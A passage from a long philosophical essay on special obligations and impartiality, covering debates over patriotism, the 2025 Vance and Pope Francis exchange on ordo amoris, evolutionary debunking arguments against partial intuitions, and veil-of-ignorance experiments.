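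She might learn this about him by realising, for instance, that he has exploited her for years. To learn it about relationships in general, she would need an argument with premises more convincing than her belief that she owes something to the people she loves. Sidgwick's principle of benevolence is one candidate, but he defended it as self-evident, and Jeske says much the same about reasons of intimacy. It might be more convincing to explain why people would believe in special obligations even if there were none, and some philosophers have looked for such an explanation in evolution.

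She would need much less than this to change how she lives. If Jeske is right that other people's needs also give everyone fundamental reasons, the woman only has to compare what her brother gains from her help with what strangers would gain from it. She could conclude that she spends too much on him while still believing that she owes him more than she owes any one stranger.

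## Whether reflection dissolves loyalty to one's country, 1984 to 2026

Loyalty to a country is harder to defend than loyalty to a brother. Scheffler, Kolodny and Keller built their accounts around friends, spouses and relatives, but most compatriots never meet.

### MacIntyre on where people learn morality

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre started the modern debate with *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), a lecture at the University of Kansas. He defined patriotism as a loyalty to a particular nation that only its own members can have. Anyone could support France in the First World War because it stood for civilisation, as Émile Durkheim urged, but only the French could be patriotic about it. A patriot admires her country's achievements partly because they are *her* country's.

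Patriotism in this sense looks like a vice if moral judgements are those that any rational person would make, whatever her nationality. On that view, which MacIntyre calls liberal morality, it matters no more where someone learned her morals than where she learned mathematics. He set out a rival view:

1. People learn moral rules only in the version that their own community follows. Many societies tell children to honour their parents, but they differ about what this involves.
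2. What justifies the rules is the good of the life that members of the community share.
3. People are easily tempted, and they stay moral largely because those around them expect it and help them.
4. So a person cut off from her community will probably lose her hold on moral standards, and loyalty to it is a precondition of morality.

If this is right, someone who steps back from every community to judge them all loses the standards she needs to do so. MacIntyre did not claim to have proved the premises, and said that everything depended on whether they were true.

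The premise about learning gives patriotism little support. Children learn arithmetic by counting particular apples, and later understand that it applies to everything else. The premise about temptation is better, because it concerns what keeps people moral as adults. But millions of people emigrate, and most of them remain moral. MacIntyre could say that they join a new community. They surely do, but then people need some community, not necessarily the one they were born into. That community need not be a country. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) quotes the philosopher Stephen Nathanson's objection that people might get their moral understanding from a family, a town or a religion.

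MacIntyre admitted that a patriot must put something beyond criticism. He thought this was "the nation conceived as a project" that links its past to its future, never the government. His example was Adam von Trott, a German executed after the failed 1944 attempt to kill Hitler. Trott wanted to preserve the Germany founded in 1871 by replacing Hitler from within. To do this he had to appear loyal to the regime, which strengthened it. MacIntyre conceded that patriotism is "a permanent source of moral danger".

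He then made the same charge against liberal morality, arguing that it leaves people's ties too open to criticism. A country needs soldiers who will risk their lives without first checking whether its cause is impartially right, so a country of liberals would depend on citizens who rejected liberalism. This shows that patriots can be useful to a country. Hare's archangel might agree, and would add that unjust wars need such soldiers as much as just wars do.

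### Goodin on compatriots and refugees

Goodin's idea that special obligations are general duties that people have divided up fits countries better than it fits families. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, began by pointing out that shared nationality doesn't simply strengthen every duty, because states may treat their own citizens worse than foreigners in several ways. A state may conscript its citizens, but international law generally forbids it to conscript foreigners. It may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property, but not property across the border. American law capped the liability of nuclear operators at $560 million, but international law would not have recognised the cap for damage in Canada if the Fermi reactor in Detroit had melted down.

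Goodin argued against the view that a country is a club whose members owe each other more because they all contribute. He replied that such a club would admit guest workers, who may contribute for decades, and would expel citizens born with disabilities so severe that they will always receive more than they contribute. Countries often deny membership to guest workers and always keep the disabled citizens, and most people think countries are right to keep those citizens.

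Goodin preferred to compare states to lifeguards and doctors. If hundreds of bathers swim out to a drowning man, they will get in each other's way, so it is better to appoint one rescuer. Hospital patients do better when each is assigned a doctor than when every doctor divides their time among all the patients. On his view, everyone has duties to everyone else, and borders similarly assign each person to a state that will carry out those duties.

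The same reasoning applies to refugees. Suppose a clerical error leaves a seriously ill patient on no doctor's list. The doctors can't say she is none of their business, because they were entitled to concentrate on their own patients only on the assumption that every patient had a doctor. Goodin thought a refugee is in the same position and becomes the responsibility of all states together. On his view, no particular state has to admit her, but it would be wrong for any state to press its own citizens' claims strongly at her expense.

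The argument also applies to people whose state cannot look after them. If one doctor has five patients and a full medicine cupboard, and another has fifty patients and an empty one, the fact that each puts her own patients first does not justify the arrangement. Goodin thought states were often in this position, and concluded that favouring compatriots is "often—perhaps ordinarily—wrong".

Some critics objected that, on this account, a poor state might have to volunteer to become a rich one's colony. Goodin answered that this would follow only if its citizens cared little about governing themselves and the colonial power really served them. That is a good answer about colonies, but it makes a state's claim on its citizens depend on how well the state does its job. A patriot may think she owes her country something even if its neighbour would run it better. Making all states jointly responsible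 for refugees also has a practical weakness, since each state can wait for the others to act. Goodin's remedy, given elsewhere in the paper, is for citizens to organise and press their own governments to do their part.

### Nussbaum's two positions

Goodin wrote about what states should do, whereas Martha Nussbaum asked whom people should regard as their own. *Patriotism and Cosmopolitanism* (Nussbaum 1994) defended the cosmopolitan, whose first allegiance is to all human beings. She took the idea from Diogenes, who called himself a citizen of the world, and from the Stoics, who thought that where people happen to be born should not be a barrier between them. The Stoic Hierocles pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with family nearest, then neighbours and fellow citizens, and humanity on the outside, and he thought the task was to draw the outer circles inward.

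Nussbaum did not ask people to stop favouring their own. She thought parents should give their own children more care because this is good for children generally, although no child matters more than another. She wanted American schools to teach much more about other countries, partly so that students would see which of their own customs were merely local. Sen also recommends this remedy for closed impartiality.

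Nussbaum's best argument was about national borders. Defenders of national pride wanted Americans to respect each other across lines of race, class and religion. She asked why this respect should stop at the border, so that people from China count as fellows once they live in the United States but not before. She argued that someone who gives deep moral importance to one arbitrary line will find it hard to explain why others should not limit their respect to their own ethnic or religious group.

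Boston Review's *Neglecting History* answered that Chinese immigrants are different because they have sworn allegiance to the universal principles of the American republic. But most Americans were born in the country and never swore allegiance to its principles, and someone in Shanghai may believe in those principles more firmly than they do. Devotion to principles is also not patriotism as MacIntyre defined it. He thought Americans had long confused the two, and that their politics was incoherent as a result.

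In Boston Review's *Spheres of Affection*, the political theorist Michael Walzer said nobody had ever offered him citizenship of the world or told him how it made decisions. He thought allegiance starts at the centre of the circles, since a person has to know what it is to have neighbours before she can regard strangers as neighbours. He also warned that cosmopolitanism has its own perversions, citing Leninist and Maoist communism. Walzer may well be right about how concern for others develops. But as with MacIntyre's premise about learning, it doesn't follow that people owe most to those they learned to care about first.

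In his reply, *Why Democracy Needs Patriotism* (Boston Review), Charles Taylor argued that democracies need citizens to take part in politics and pay for each other's needs, and he doubted that they would do this without a strong sense of belonging together. He also argued that people will rally round some common identity in any case. In India, he thought, only a secular idea of the nation could defeat Hindu chauvinism.

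These replies did not persuade Nussbaum immediately. According to *Cosmopolitan Patriots*, she reaffirmed the cosmopolitan ideal in the closing essay of *For Love of Country*, which collected responses from sixteen writers. But Nussbaum (2008), in *Toward a globally sensitive patriotism*, withdrew two claims that she had tentatively made in her earlier work, namely that duties to humanity always come first and that particular obligations derive from universal ones. She gave two reasons:

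- She had come to accept Rawls's later view that a state's principles should be acceptable to reasonable citizens with very different religions and philosophies. Many of them value particular attachments for their own sake, so a state cannot be founded on the denial that such attachments count.
- She had thought further about the Stoics, especially Marcus Aurelius, and decided that life without particular attachments would be empty for most people.

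She now thought that people should accept some strong duties to humanity and then ask how far they may devote themselves to the people and places they love. She expected people to keep going back and forth between the two, with no final formula.

Nussbaum's change of mind is a recorded case of long and careful reflection that did not end in pure cosmopolitanism. Like Nagel's, it is only one case, and it supports attachments to people more than it supports patriotism. A woman could find life empty without her parents and friends and feel very little about her country. When Nussbaum argues for patriotism itself, her reasons are largely impartial, and Goodin could accept nearly all of them. In her view, democratic nation-states are good for all human beings because they give people a say in the laws they live under, but these states can't last, or ask the rich to pay for the poor or for foreign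 aid, unless citizens feel something for them. She thinks songs, stories and shared memories arouse such feelings better than abstract principles do.

### Miller on nations and the accident of birth

David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, argues that duties to compatriots need not derive from duties to everyone. In his view, a group gives its members special duties if it is valuable in itself, it is not inherently unjust, and the duties are integral to the relationship. He thinks nations can meet all three conditions. Their members must still weigh these duties against others, such as respecting the human rights of foreigners, and he thinks the priority between them depends on the specific duties in conflict.

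Miller also objects that calling nationality "morally arbitrary" begs the question, in a reply to the philosopher Nils Holtug reproduced in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*. This seems right, because if the accident of birth cancelled duties to compatriots, it would also cancel a daughter's duties to her mother. An impartialist who wants to reject only the national duties needs another difference between a nation and a family. The obvious place to look is Miller's first condition, because it is much easier to see why a friendship is valuable in itself than why membership in a nation of fifty million is.

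### Keller's charge of bad faith

Simon Keller defends a husband's special reason to save his drowning wife, but he thinks that loyalty to a country is a vice. Keller (2009), in *Against patriotism*, begins by confessing how he watches Geelong, an Australian football team. When the umpire rules against Geelong, he usually believes that the umpire is wrong, although the umpire is much closer to the play. Keller thinks that patriots treat evidence about their countries in a similar way. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, runs roughly as follows:

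1. A patriot believes that her country has virtues and achievements that make it worthy of her loyalty.
2. But she is loyal to it because it is hers. If a neighbouring country turned out to have more of these virtues, she would not transfer her loyalty.
3. So she has a motive to believe that her country has them, whatever the evidence.
4. She can't admit to this motive and remain a patriot, so she hides it from herself, which is bad faith.

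Callan (2011), in *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, contrasts patriotism with love within a family. A son can love his father and think him an unremarkable man, so he has no need to deceive himself. A second son, who came to believe that his love was justified only if his father was better than other fathers, would start making excuses for him. Keller thinks that patriots are always in this second son's position, because someone who thought her country worthless would not be a patriot. Callan gives the example of young American infantrymen in the Second World War who believed that their country made the best tanks. The brighter ones noticed that German tanks outgunned American ones, and had to explain this away.

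A patriot might say that she loves her country simply because it is her home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that this would count as patriotism, though not a virtuous kind. Callan thinks patriots have a better answer if they love a people and its future rather than a state or a glorious past. He describes Zarah Ghahramani, a student whom the Iranian authorities tortured in Tehran's Evin prison. She consoled herself with the thought that, if she survived, "I will still have Iran." On Callan's account, her love of Iran requires only that tens of millions of Iranians deserve just institutions and can reasonably hope to create them, so she doesn't need to believe anything flattering about the country's record.

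Callan shows that a patriot can avoid bad faith. But on his account, the worth of Iranian lives justifies Ghahramani's loyalty, and that worth gives everybody a reason to want a just Iran. If someone asks why she should work for Iran and not for Burma, the natural answer is that she speaks the language, knows the people and can do more good there. That answer is impartial, like the one Jackson gave about families. So Callan defends the patriot's honesty by giving up the idea that "my country" is a reason in itself, which MacIntyre thought essential.

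In *The trouble with patriotism*, Sardoč's 2023 interview with Keller, Keller said that "the anti-patriots are winning" among philosophers, because those who still defend patriotism defend narrower versions of it. This is a fair description of Callan and the later Nussbaum. Keller also noted that populist nationalism was growing, so however philosophers' views have changed on reflection, voters' views have not generally changed in the same way.

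### Why a country is easier to give up than a child

The political theorist George Kateb thinks it irrational to risk one's life for a country. William Galston asked him, in *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (Cato Unbound, 2008), why it should be admirable for parents to die for their children but not for citizens to die for their country. Someone who accepts special obligations to family can point to at least three differences between the two cases.

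Compatriots are mostly strangers. On Kolodny's view, a relationship gives people reasons for partiality because of what they have been through together, and a woman in Glasgow has been through nothing with most people in Plymouth. She may have shared much more with a colleague in Oslo. If she reflects on why she feels closer to the people in Plymouth, she won't find memories of them, whereas she would find memories of her brother if she thought about him.

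A nation's history is also easier to discredit than a family's. Kateb calls a country an abstraction, made up partly of false memories and largely invented kinship. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people have to imagine any community whose members can't all meet, but that such a community can still be real. This doesn't address the charge that people believe false things about their countries. MacIntyre himself held that patriotism would be irrational towards a nation that had replaced its true history with a largely fictitious one, and a citizen with access to a good library can check whether her nation has done so. In a family, a mother who learns that her son has lied about his past will be upset, but he is still the son she brought up.

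Finally, governments can change who one's compatriots are. Czechs and Slovaks shared a country on 31 December 1992 and were foreigners to each other the next day. It is hard to believe that a woman in Brno lost a deep moral tie to everyone in Bratislava at midnight, but it is just as hard to say that nothing changed, since she would no longer vote with them or pay for their pensions.

Their institutions changed, and institutions provide the best defense of special obligations to compatriots. A state forces its people to pay for the same police, courts and hospitals, so they can reasonably demand a say in how it does this and a fair share of the results. Foreigners don't live under the same laws and taxes, so they don't have the same claim. *In defense of a reasonable patriotism* (Galston, 2018) adds that democratic politics can take place only within separate political communities. These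 arguments don't depend on heroic history or on affection for people in Plymouth, so reflection is much less likely to undermine them.

But this reply supports something more modest than patriotism. It gives guest workers who pay taxes a better claim than citizens who have lived abroad for forty years. It explains what a citizen owes through her taxes and her vote, but gives her no reason to prefer a charity at home to a more effective one overseas. It also fails to distinguish citizens from refugees turned away at the border, since the state uses force against those refugees too, and they have no say in its laws.

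### A test of reflection on immigration

In September 2019 James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and colleagues at Stanford University held America in One Room, a deliberative poll, to study how time and information affect voters' opinions. The 523 participants were registered voters selected to represent the American electorate. They answered a questionnaire and received briefing materials with arguments on each side. They then spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration and four other issues in moderated small groups and questioning experts and politicians. Afterwards they answered the questionnaire again. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending.

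The largest changes on immigration were among Republicans. Before the event, 79 per cent of them wanted to require undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States legally. Afterwards, 40 per cent did. Their support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66 to 34 per cent.

These are large shifts for one weekend, in the direction Godwin would have predicted, but a voter can change her mind about a policy without caring less about her compatriots. She might learn that farms and hospitals depend on undocumented workers, and decide that deporting them would hurt Americans. Democrats also became less enthusiastic about some expensive proposals from the left, which suggests that the discussions made people more moderate in general, not only more generous to foreigners. The participants had also met people unlike themselves and heard their stories, so the weekend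 tested much more than the effect of reflection. To find out whether their loyalties had changed, the organisers would have had to ask how much Americans should sacrifice for foreigners when Americans gain nothing in return.

### Vance, Pope Francis and the order of love

In late January 2025, US Vice President JD Vance, a convert to Catholicism, told Fox News that it was "a very Christian concept" to love one's family first, then one's neighbour, community and fellow citizens, and to attend to the rest of the world after that. He accused the far left of inverting this order. When Rory Stewart, a former British minister, called the idea more tribal than Christian, Vance told him to look up *ordo amoris*, Latin for "order of love". He asked whether Stewart really thought he had the same duties to his own children as to a stranger thousands of miles away.

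Hardly anyone would say yes to that question, but this doesn't establish what Vance needed to show, because the administration's policy put citizens ahead of foreigners, not children ahead of strangers. Someone can be certain that she owes more to her daughter than to a stranger in Honduras and still doubt that she owes more to a stranger in Ohio than to the one in Honduras.

On 10 February Pope Francis wrote to the American bishops about the government's mass deportation programme. He did not name Vance, but he wrote that Christian love is "not a concentric expansion of interests" that reaches other people little by little. He said that people discover the true *ordo amoris* by meditating on a love that builds "a fraternity open to all, without exception", and on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller rescues an injured stranger whom others have passed by. He also recognised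 a nation's right to protect its communities from people who have committed serious crimes.

The writer Kat Armas argued in the *National Catholic Reporter* that Jesus does not ask people to rank their love for others. Cardinal Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV three months later, shared the article on social media.

The theologians Vance invoked do rank people, though not quite as he did. Augustine wrote that people should love everyone equally but, since they cannot help everyone, should look first to those whom time, place or circumstance has brought closest to them. This is much closer to Goodin's lifeguard than to MacIntyre's patriot. Thomas Aquinas gave relationships more weight in themselves, but he did not rank them in a single order. He thought that kin come first in some matters, fellow citizens in civic ones and fellow soldiers in war, and that one should help a stranger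 in extreme need before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent.

Vance was therefore right that the tradition contains an order of love, and Armas's headline claim goes further than Augustine or Aquinas did. But neither Augustine nor Aquinas offers much support for using that order to justify deportations. An undocumented family may be in urgent need and may have lived on the same street for twenty years. By Vance's own list, they come, as neighbours, before a fellow citizen on the other side of the country.

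## Evolutionary arguments against partial intuitions, from 1981

Even without knowing about *ordo amoris*, a biologist would expect evolution to make people feel roughly as Vance does, with family first and distant strangers last. Peter Singer has argued since 1981 that this evolutionary origin is a reason to be suspicious of such feelings.

### Why natural selection favours kin and partners

An animal that risks its life for another will tend to leave fewer descendants, so one might expect natural selection to eliminate altruism. The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 why it doesn't. Close relatives share many genes, so a gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative when

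*r* × *B* > *C*

*C* is what the helper loses and *B* is what the relative gains, both counted in surviving offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose a woman would have one fewer child if she helped her sister, but her sister could raise three more. Half of three is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours helping. If she helped a cousin instead, an eighth of three is only 0.375, so selection would work against it. For a stranger, *r* is close to zero, so hardly any benefit would be large enough for selection to favour helping.

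The biologist J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) point out that at those numbers his genes would only break even, and that he would need to save three brothers or nine cousins for a net genetic gain.

Selection can also favour helping people who will return the favour. Singer (1981), in *The Expanding Circle*, imagines a swimmer with a 50 per cent chance of drowning, whom a rescue would leave with a 5 per cent chance while exposing the rescuer to a 5 per cent risk. Two people who each rescue the other once each face two 5 per cent risks instead of one 50 per cent risk. Selection favours such exchanges only if those who take help and never give it lose out, which requires animals that can recognise one another and meet repeatedly. A refugee on another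 continent is neither a relative nor likely to return the favour.

### Singer's widening circle

Singer thought ethics began when our ancestors had to defend their habits to one another. A dog can growl at one stranger and wag her tail at the next without explaining herself. But if a woman says that she may take other people's nuts and nobody may take hers, her tribe will ask why, and "Because it benefits me" won't satisfy them. She might say that great warriors deserve more nuts, but then she must accept a smaller share if her fighting skills decline.

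Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, since people who step on to go a few metres may find it hard to get off before the top. Once a woman accepts that her interests count for no more than those of others in her tribe, she can ask why her tribe's interests should count for more than another tribe's. She has already rejected answers like "because it is mine". Singer thought the same reasoning led beyond nations and races to every creature that can feel pleasure or pain. One of his examples is the old European practice of confiscating a foreigner's property when he died. France abolished it in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood, soon restored it for foreigners whose countries had not done the same, and abolished it for all foreigners in 1819.

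The example also shows a weakness in the argument. After the reform, a German with a house in France could leave it to his children, as French parents already could, so the reform let more people favour their own. Likewise, a tribe that demands disinterested reasons can accept the rule that all parents should put their own children first, because the rule gives every parent the same claim. Singer himself says that moral systems everywhere recognise special obligations within such a framework. So the escalator may lead to second-order impartiality towards everyone on earth and still leave first-order partiality in place.

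Singer answered this in 1981 by asking whether the rule about parents was just someone's preference or an objective truth. If it was a preference, it should count for no more than anyone else's preferences, and he found the idea of objective moral truths too mysterious to accept. He withdrew this argument in an afterword to the 2011 edition. The claim that one's own interests matter no more than other people's is itself a value judgement, and a critic could call it a mere preference too. Singer had become more open to objective moral truth, but he still needed a reason to think that it included impartiality and not partiality.

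### The argument of 2012

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, found their reason in an argument meant to undermine objective morality altogether. The philosopher Sharon Street had argued in 2006 that evolution shaped people's values to help them survive and reproduce, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values also matched a set of independent moral truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer accepted this about most moral beliefs but made an exception for Sidgwick's principle of universal benevolence, on which each person should give anyone else's good the same weight as her own. They argued roughly as follows:

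1. A belief loses its justification if the best explanation of it is a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true, unless the belief has independent support.
2. Natural selection is such a process, and it explains why people believe that they have more reason to help themselves and their kin than to help strangers.
3. Natural selection does not explain belief in universal benevolence, because people who acted on it would spend on strangers what they could have spent on their own offspring.
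4. The best explanation of that belief is the ability to reason. This ability evolved because it solved practical problems, but it also allows people to grasp truths that are useless for survival, such as those of advanced mathematics.
5. So universal benevolence keeps its justification, and its partial rivals lose theirs.

If this is right, Sidgwick's conflict between self-interest and benevolence is resolved, because only benevolence still has a claim to be rational. A woman's belief that she owes her brother special help would also be in doubt if her only evidence was that it seemed obvious.

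### What evolution explains

The argument works less well against self-interest, its official target, than against family loyalty. In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) points out that the egoism Sidgwick worried about is the view that people have reason to promote *only* their own good. Natural selection would hardly favour that view, since parents who acted on it would neglect their children. Roger Crisp has made the same objection. Singer and de Lazari-Radek conceded in 2016 that selection would not produce pure egoism, but replied that looking after oneself usually helps one to reproduce, while looking after strangers usually does the opposite. That is true and explains why people care about themselves, but it doesn't explain why anyone would believe that nobody else matters.

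Family loyalty fits the theory much better, though not perfectly. Hooker suggested that the argument does not apply to part of common-sense morality, because most people would rather give a large benefit to an elderly relative who can have no more children than a small one to a young relative who can. Singer and de Lazari-Radek replied that universal benevolence also favours the larger benefit. They added that if common sense favours the elderly relative over a stranger who would gain even more, people may believe this because they learned their morals from parents and elders, who stood to gain by teaching it.

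This second answer makes it harder to apply the argument only to partiality. If a belief is suspect because it served the people who taught it, one also has to ask who gained from teaching universal benevolence. Kahane allows that further inquiry might trace belief in universal benevolence to evolution too, or to some useful social function. He also warns that philosophers tend to find evolutionary explanations for the views they already reject. Singer's 1981 account suggests an evolutionary explanation for impartiality. If people had to justify themselves to their group, those who could sound impartial would have got their way more often, and the habit could have spread whether or not impartiality was true. Singer would say that people then reasoned their way to more impartiality than the group required, but this supports impartiality only if their reasoning led them to the truth.

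Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity*, raises this point against the fourth step. If belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of a generally useful ability to reason, that explains why people hold it, and we need not add that it is true. The comparison with mathematics is also weaker than it looks. Ancestors who counted lions wrongly would have died, so we have good reason to trust the simple arithmetic on which advanced mathematics builds, but mistakes about what they owed to strangers would not have had similar consequences.

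Even someone who trusts reason may doubt that it supports the principle. Davies (2015) argues that Sidgwick's premise, that no individual's good is more important than another's from the point of view of the universe, is ambiguous. It could be true because everyone's good is equally important from that point of view, or because no one's good matters at all. On the second reading, nothing follows about helping strangers.

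Besides making an evolutionary argument, de Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted careful thinkers to have reached the principle independently, and cited leading figures in Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which takes its title from their article, replies that these traditions mostly base beneficence on roles or reciprocity, which is very different from Sidgwick's abstract principle. One could also cite them for the view that some self-love is reasonable. Crisp adds that the vast majority of rational people would probably reject Sidgwick's claim that it is "certainly not" self-evident that parents owe more to their own children.

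### Kahane's dilemma about pain

In his main objection, Kahane grants everything de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about the origins of partiality and benevolence. Universal benevolence doesn't specify what is good for anyone, so Singer's conclusions about famine also depend on the belief that suffering is bad, and hardly any belief is easier to explain by natural selection. As Street observed, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would leave few descendants. Kahane adds that selection could not have favoured parental concern by itself, because a mother who put her daughter first could not help her without some idea that pain and death are bad for the girl.

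If an evolutionary origin undermines the belief that a mother has special reason to help her daughter, it should also undermine the belief that the daughter's pain is bad. The views of a good life that survive this argument would be ones with no obvious evolutionary advantage, such as celibate communion with God, and an impartialist who accepted one of them might have no reason to send anybody food.

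De Lazari-Radek and Singer had noticed the problem and replied that if evolution could explain away every theory of well-being, it would give no reason to prefer one to another. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. The members should not simply go back to disagreeing about why he is great.

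An impartialist could insist that the belief that pain is bad survives careful reflection, whatever its origin. But many people say the same of their belief that they should put their children first. A partialist will ask why relying on a strong conviction would be legitimate in the first case but not in the second.

Bramble's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (2017) offers the most direct defence of the 2012 argument. He suggests that Kahane and Street have the order of events backwards. Perhaps early creatures hated pain, because it really is bad, before injuries caused any. Creatures that happened to feel pain when injured would then have taken more care to avoid injury and left more offspring. Evolution would have used an already correct response to pain rather than created that response.

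Bramble admits that the hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury may have evolved together, in which case the debunking explanation would succeed. He thinks this unlikely because pain seems to deserve creatures' hatred, and doesn't feel like an arbitrary sensation they happen to dislike. That is persuasive about pain, but a mother could also say that her daughter seems to deserve her love. Bramble's best reply would be that anyone who feels pain finds it awful, whereas only a few people find this girl more important than other children. But partialists expect this, since they think the girl gives special reasons only to those who are close to her.

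### An explanation of love and a reason to care

Kahane stresses that evolutionary explanations cannot show that a moral belief is false, and at most remove one's justification for holding it. Hauskeller goes further, arguing that the fact that an attitude evolved is no reason to give it up. If people need a healthy concern for themselves to survive, and want to survive, they can rationally go on putting themselves first, although they should doubt that an objective moral truth requires it. The same could be said of love. Natural selection may explain why a father loves his son, but it isn't his reason for looking after the boy, and learning about it gives him no reason to stop.

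This reply is strongest for people who think, as Williams did, that reasons depend on what someone cares about. On their view, there is no independent moral truth that evolution could have led us away from. If a father values his son non-instrumentally, that can give him reasons even if evolution explains why he does, and the impartialist has to explain why someone who doesn't care equally about everyone should act as if he did. Kahane notes that giving up objective values would also save the claim that pain is bad, but would make universal benevolence very hard to defend.

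Partialists who believe in objective reasons, as Ross did, need a different answer. They can say that if parents do have special reasons to care for their children, then natural selection led parents to a true belief by favouring those who held it. This assumes what is in dispute, but people can't show that their eyesight is reliable without relying on what they see, either, and few conclude that they should stop trusting it. However, a clan that despises outsiders could defend its contempt in the same way. The answer therefore protects a belief only from the objection that evolution produced it, and doesn't make the belief any more plausible.

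### How much confidence to give up

De Lazari-Radek and Singer have never claimed to have proved their case, and in 2016 they called the argument "persuasive but not decisive". Parfit, who shared much of their outlook, also thought it had some force.

Crisp once defended a version of Sidgwick's dualism, but by 2025 he had moved towards impartiality. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason and another whose inhabitants are completely unselfish, and finds it easier to doubt the rationality of those who waste value. He also doubts that the self is substantial enough to support egoism. But his principle is only that there is a reason to produce the greatest happiness *other things being equal*, and he says that the value of partiality to friends and relatives might outweigh it, so his doubts about self-interest don't rule out special obligations. Because equally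 capable philosophers disagree about these questions, he recommends suspending judgement.

The evolutionary argument gives people grounds to trust some of their partial intuitions less, because natural selection would have made parents feel that strangers count for very little whether or not that is true. It does not remove partial reasons, however, and Kahane's dilemma makes it doubtful that the argument can discredit belief in them without discrediting too much else. Someone who learns that her bathroom scales were built to please customers should doubt the exact figure, but she shouldn't conclude that she weighs nothing. Similarly, a mother's certainty that she owes her daughter *something* extra may survive. Her feeling that a second bicycle for her daughter matters more than a stranger's life deserves much less trust, particularly as she would have trouble defending it on any other ground.

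The argument also does more damage to duties based on blood ties than to duties based on relationships. Suppose a woman learns that a hospital mixed up two babies and that the brother she grew up with is not related to her. By Hamilton's rule, helping him does not help spread her genes, but she would probably still think she owed him help, and could point to their thirty years together as the reason. Evolution may explain that response too, since for most of human history the children people grew up with were usually relatives. But if she feels a sudden duty to the stranger who is her biological brother, and her only justification is that they have the same parents, she has much better reason to suspect that the feeling is only an effect of her genes.

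## Experiments with the veil of ignorance, 2019 to 2026

Learning where a loyalty came from may not change how people act on it, but imagining that they could be any of the people affected sometimes does. Psychologists and economists have measured the effect of this exercise, known as the veil of ignorance, since 2019. Harsanyi and Rawls used it to work out what rational people would choose. The experimenters ask ordinary people to reason from behind the veil, and then see what they decide without it.

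### Seven experiments on the greater good

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments, four of them preregistered, with 6,261 participants in total. The veil group first read a dilemma, imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the people affected, and said what they would selfishly want the decision-maker to do. They then read the ordinary version of the same dilemma and gave a moral judgement or made a choice. In the simpler experiments, the control group read and answered only the ordinary version.

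In the most familiar dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Relatively few people approve of pushing. Behind the veil, though, a participant would have a 5 in 6 chance of living if the decision-maker pushed, and a 1 in 6 chance otherwise. The other dilemmas have much the same structure:

| Dilemma | The one | The many | Odds of being the one |
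|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Person on the bridge | Five people on the track | 1 in 6 |
| Hospital | Patient now on oxygen | Nine earthquake victims who need it | 1 in 10 |
| Driverless car | Passenger | Nine pedestrians | 1 in 10 |
| Charity | Blind American | Two blind Indians | 1 in 3 |

In all four, people who had done the exercise were more likely to choose the greater good afterwards. They predictably wanted the better odds behind the veil, but their answers also carried over to the ordinary dilemma. That result is more interesting, because someone could want to be among the five survivors and still think that pushing a man to his death is murder.

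The exercise also makes people work with numbers and imagine being someone else, and either might have changed their answers. So in one experiment with 735 people, Huang and colleagues gave the control group a nearly identical exercise about the driverless car, but with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger instead of 1 in 10. The control group did the same sort of calculation as the veil group, but was less willing afterwards to let the car sacrifice its passenger. The effect therefore seems to depend on having an equal chance of being each person.

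This comparison alone does not rule out another explanation. The reversed odds give a selfish person a reason to want the passenger saved, so both groups may simply have stuck to their first answers. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, the pull of a first answer on later ones, cannot explain their results. Some desire for consistency would not be a problem for them anyway, since people who seek reflective equilibrium are supposed to make their judgements consistent. A partialist would instead ask why the wishes of someone who might be anyone should bind a woman who knows whose sister she is.

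The dilemmas also leave out the benefits of loyalty, such as having devoted parents. These benefits matter when people behind the veil choose a rule for their whole lives, but participants considered only a single emergency, one donation or a policy for one kind of crash. In such cases, selfish reasoning from behind the veil nearly always favours helping the larger number of people.

### Two Indians or one American

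Only the charity dilemma involves a special tie, the one between compatriots. The participants were Americans, and $200 would cure either two Indians or one American (Brancaccio and Shin 2020, *Want to be fair?*). According to Suttie (2019), in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*, the researchers told participants that they would send a real $200 to the charity chosen by one randomly selected participant. People who had done the veil exercise were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

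This is better evidence about loyalty than the shifts at America in One Room, where voters may have decided that admitting foreigners was good for Americans. In this experiment, sending the money to India meant that an American stayed blind. Selfishness can't explain the result either, since participants were giving away the researchers' money. Greene told Suttie that people are naturally inclined towards those closer to them, and that the exercise gives more weight to impartiality.

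But the Indian charity also cured twice as many people. A participant might have preferred the American charity because she trusted it more, or because she hadn't thought much about the numbers, which the veil exercise makes very hard to ignore. To test whether the exercise led participants to give less weight to nationality itself, researchers could offer some participants two American charities, one of which cures twice as many people, and see whether the exercise has a smaller effect on their choices.

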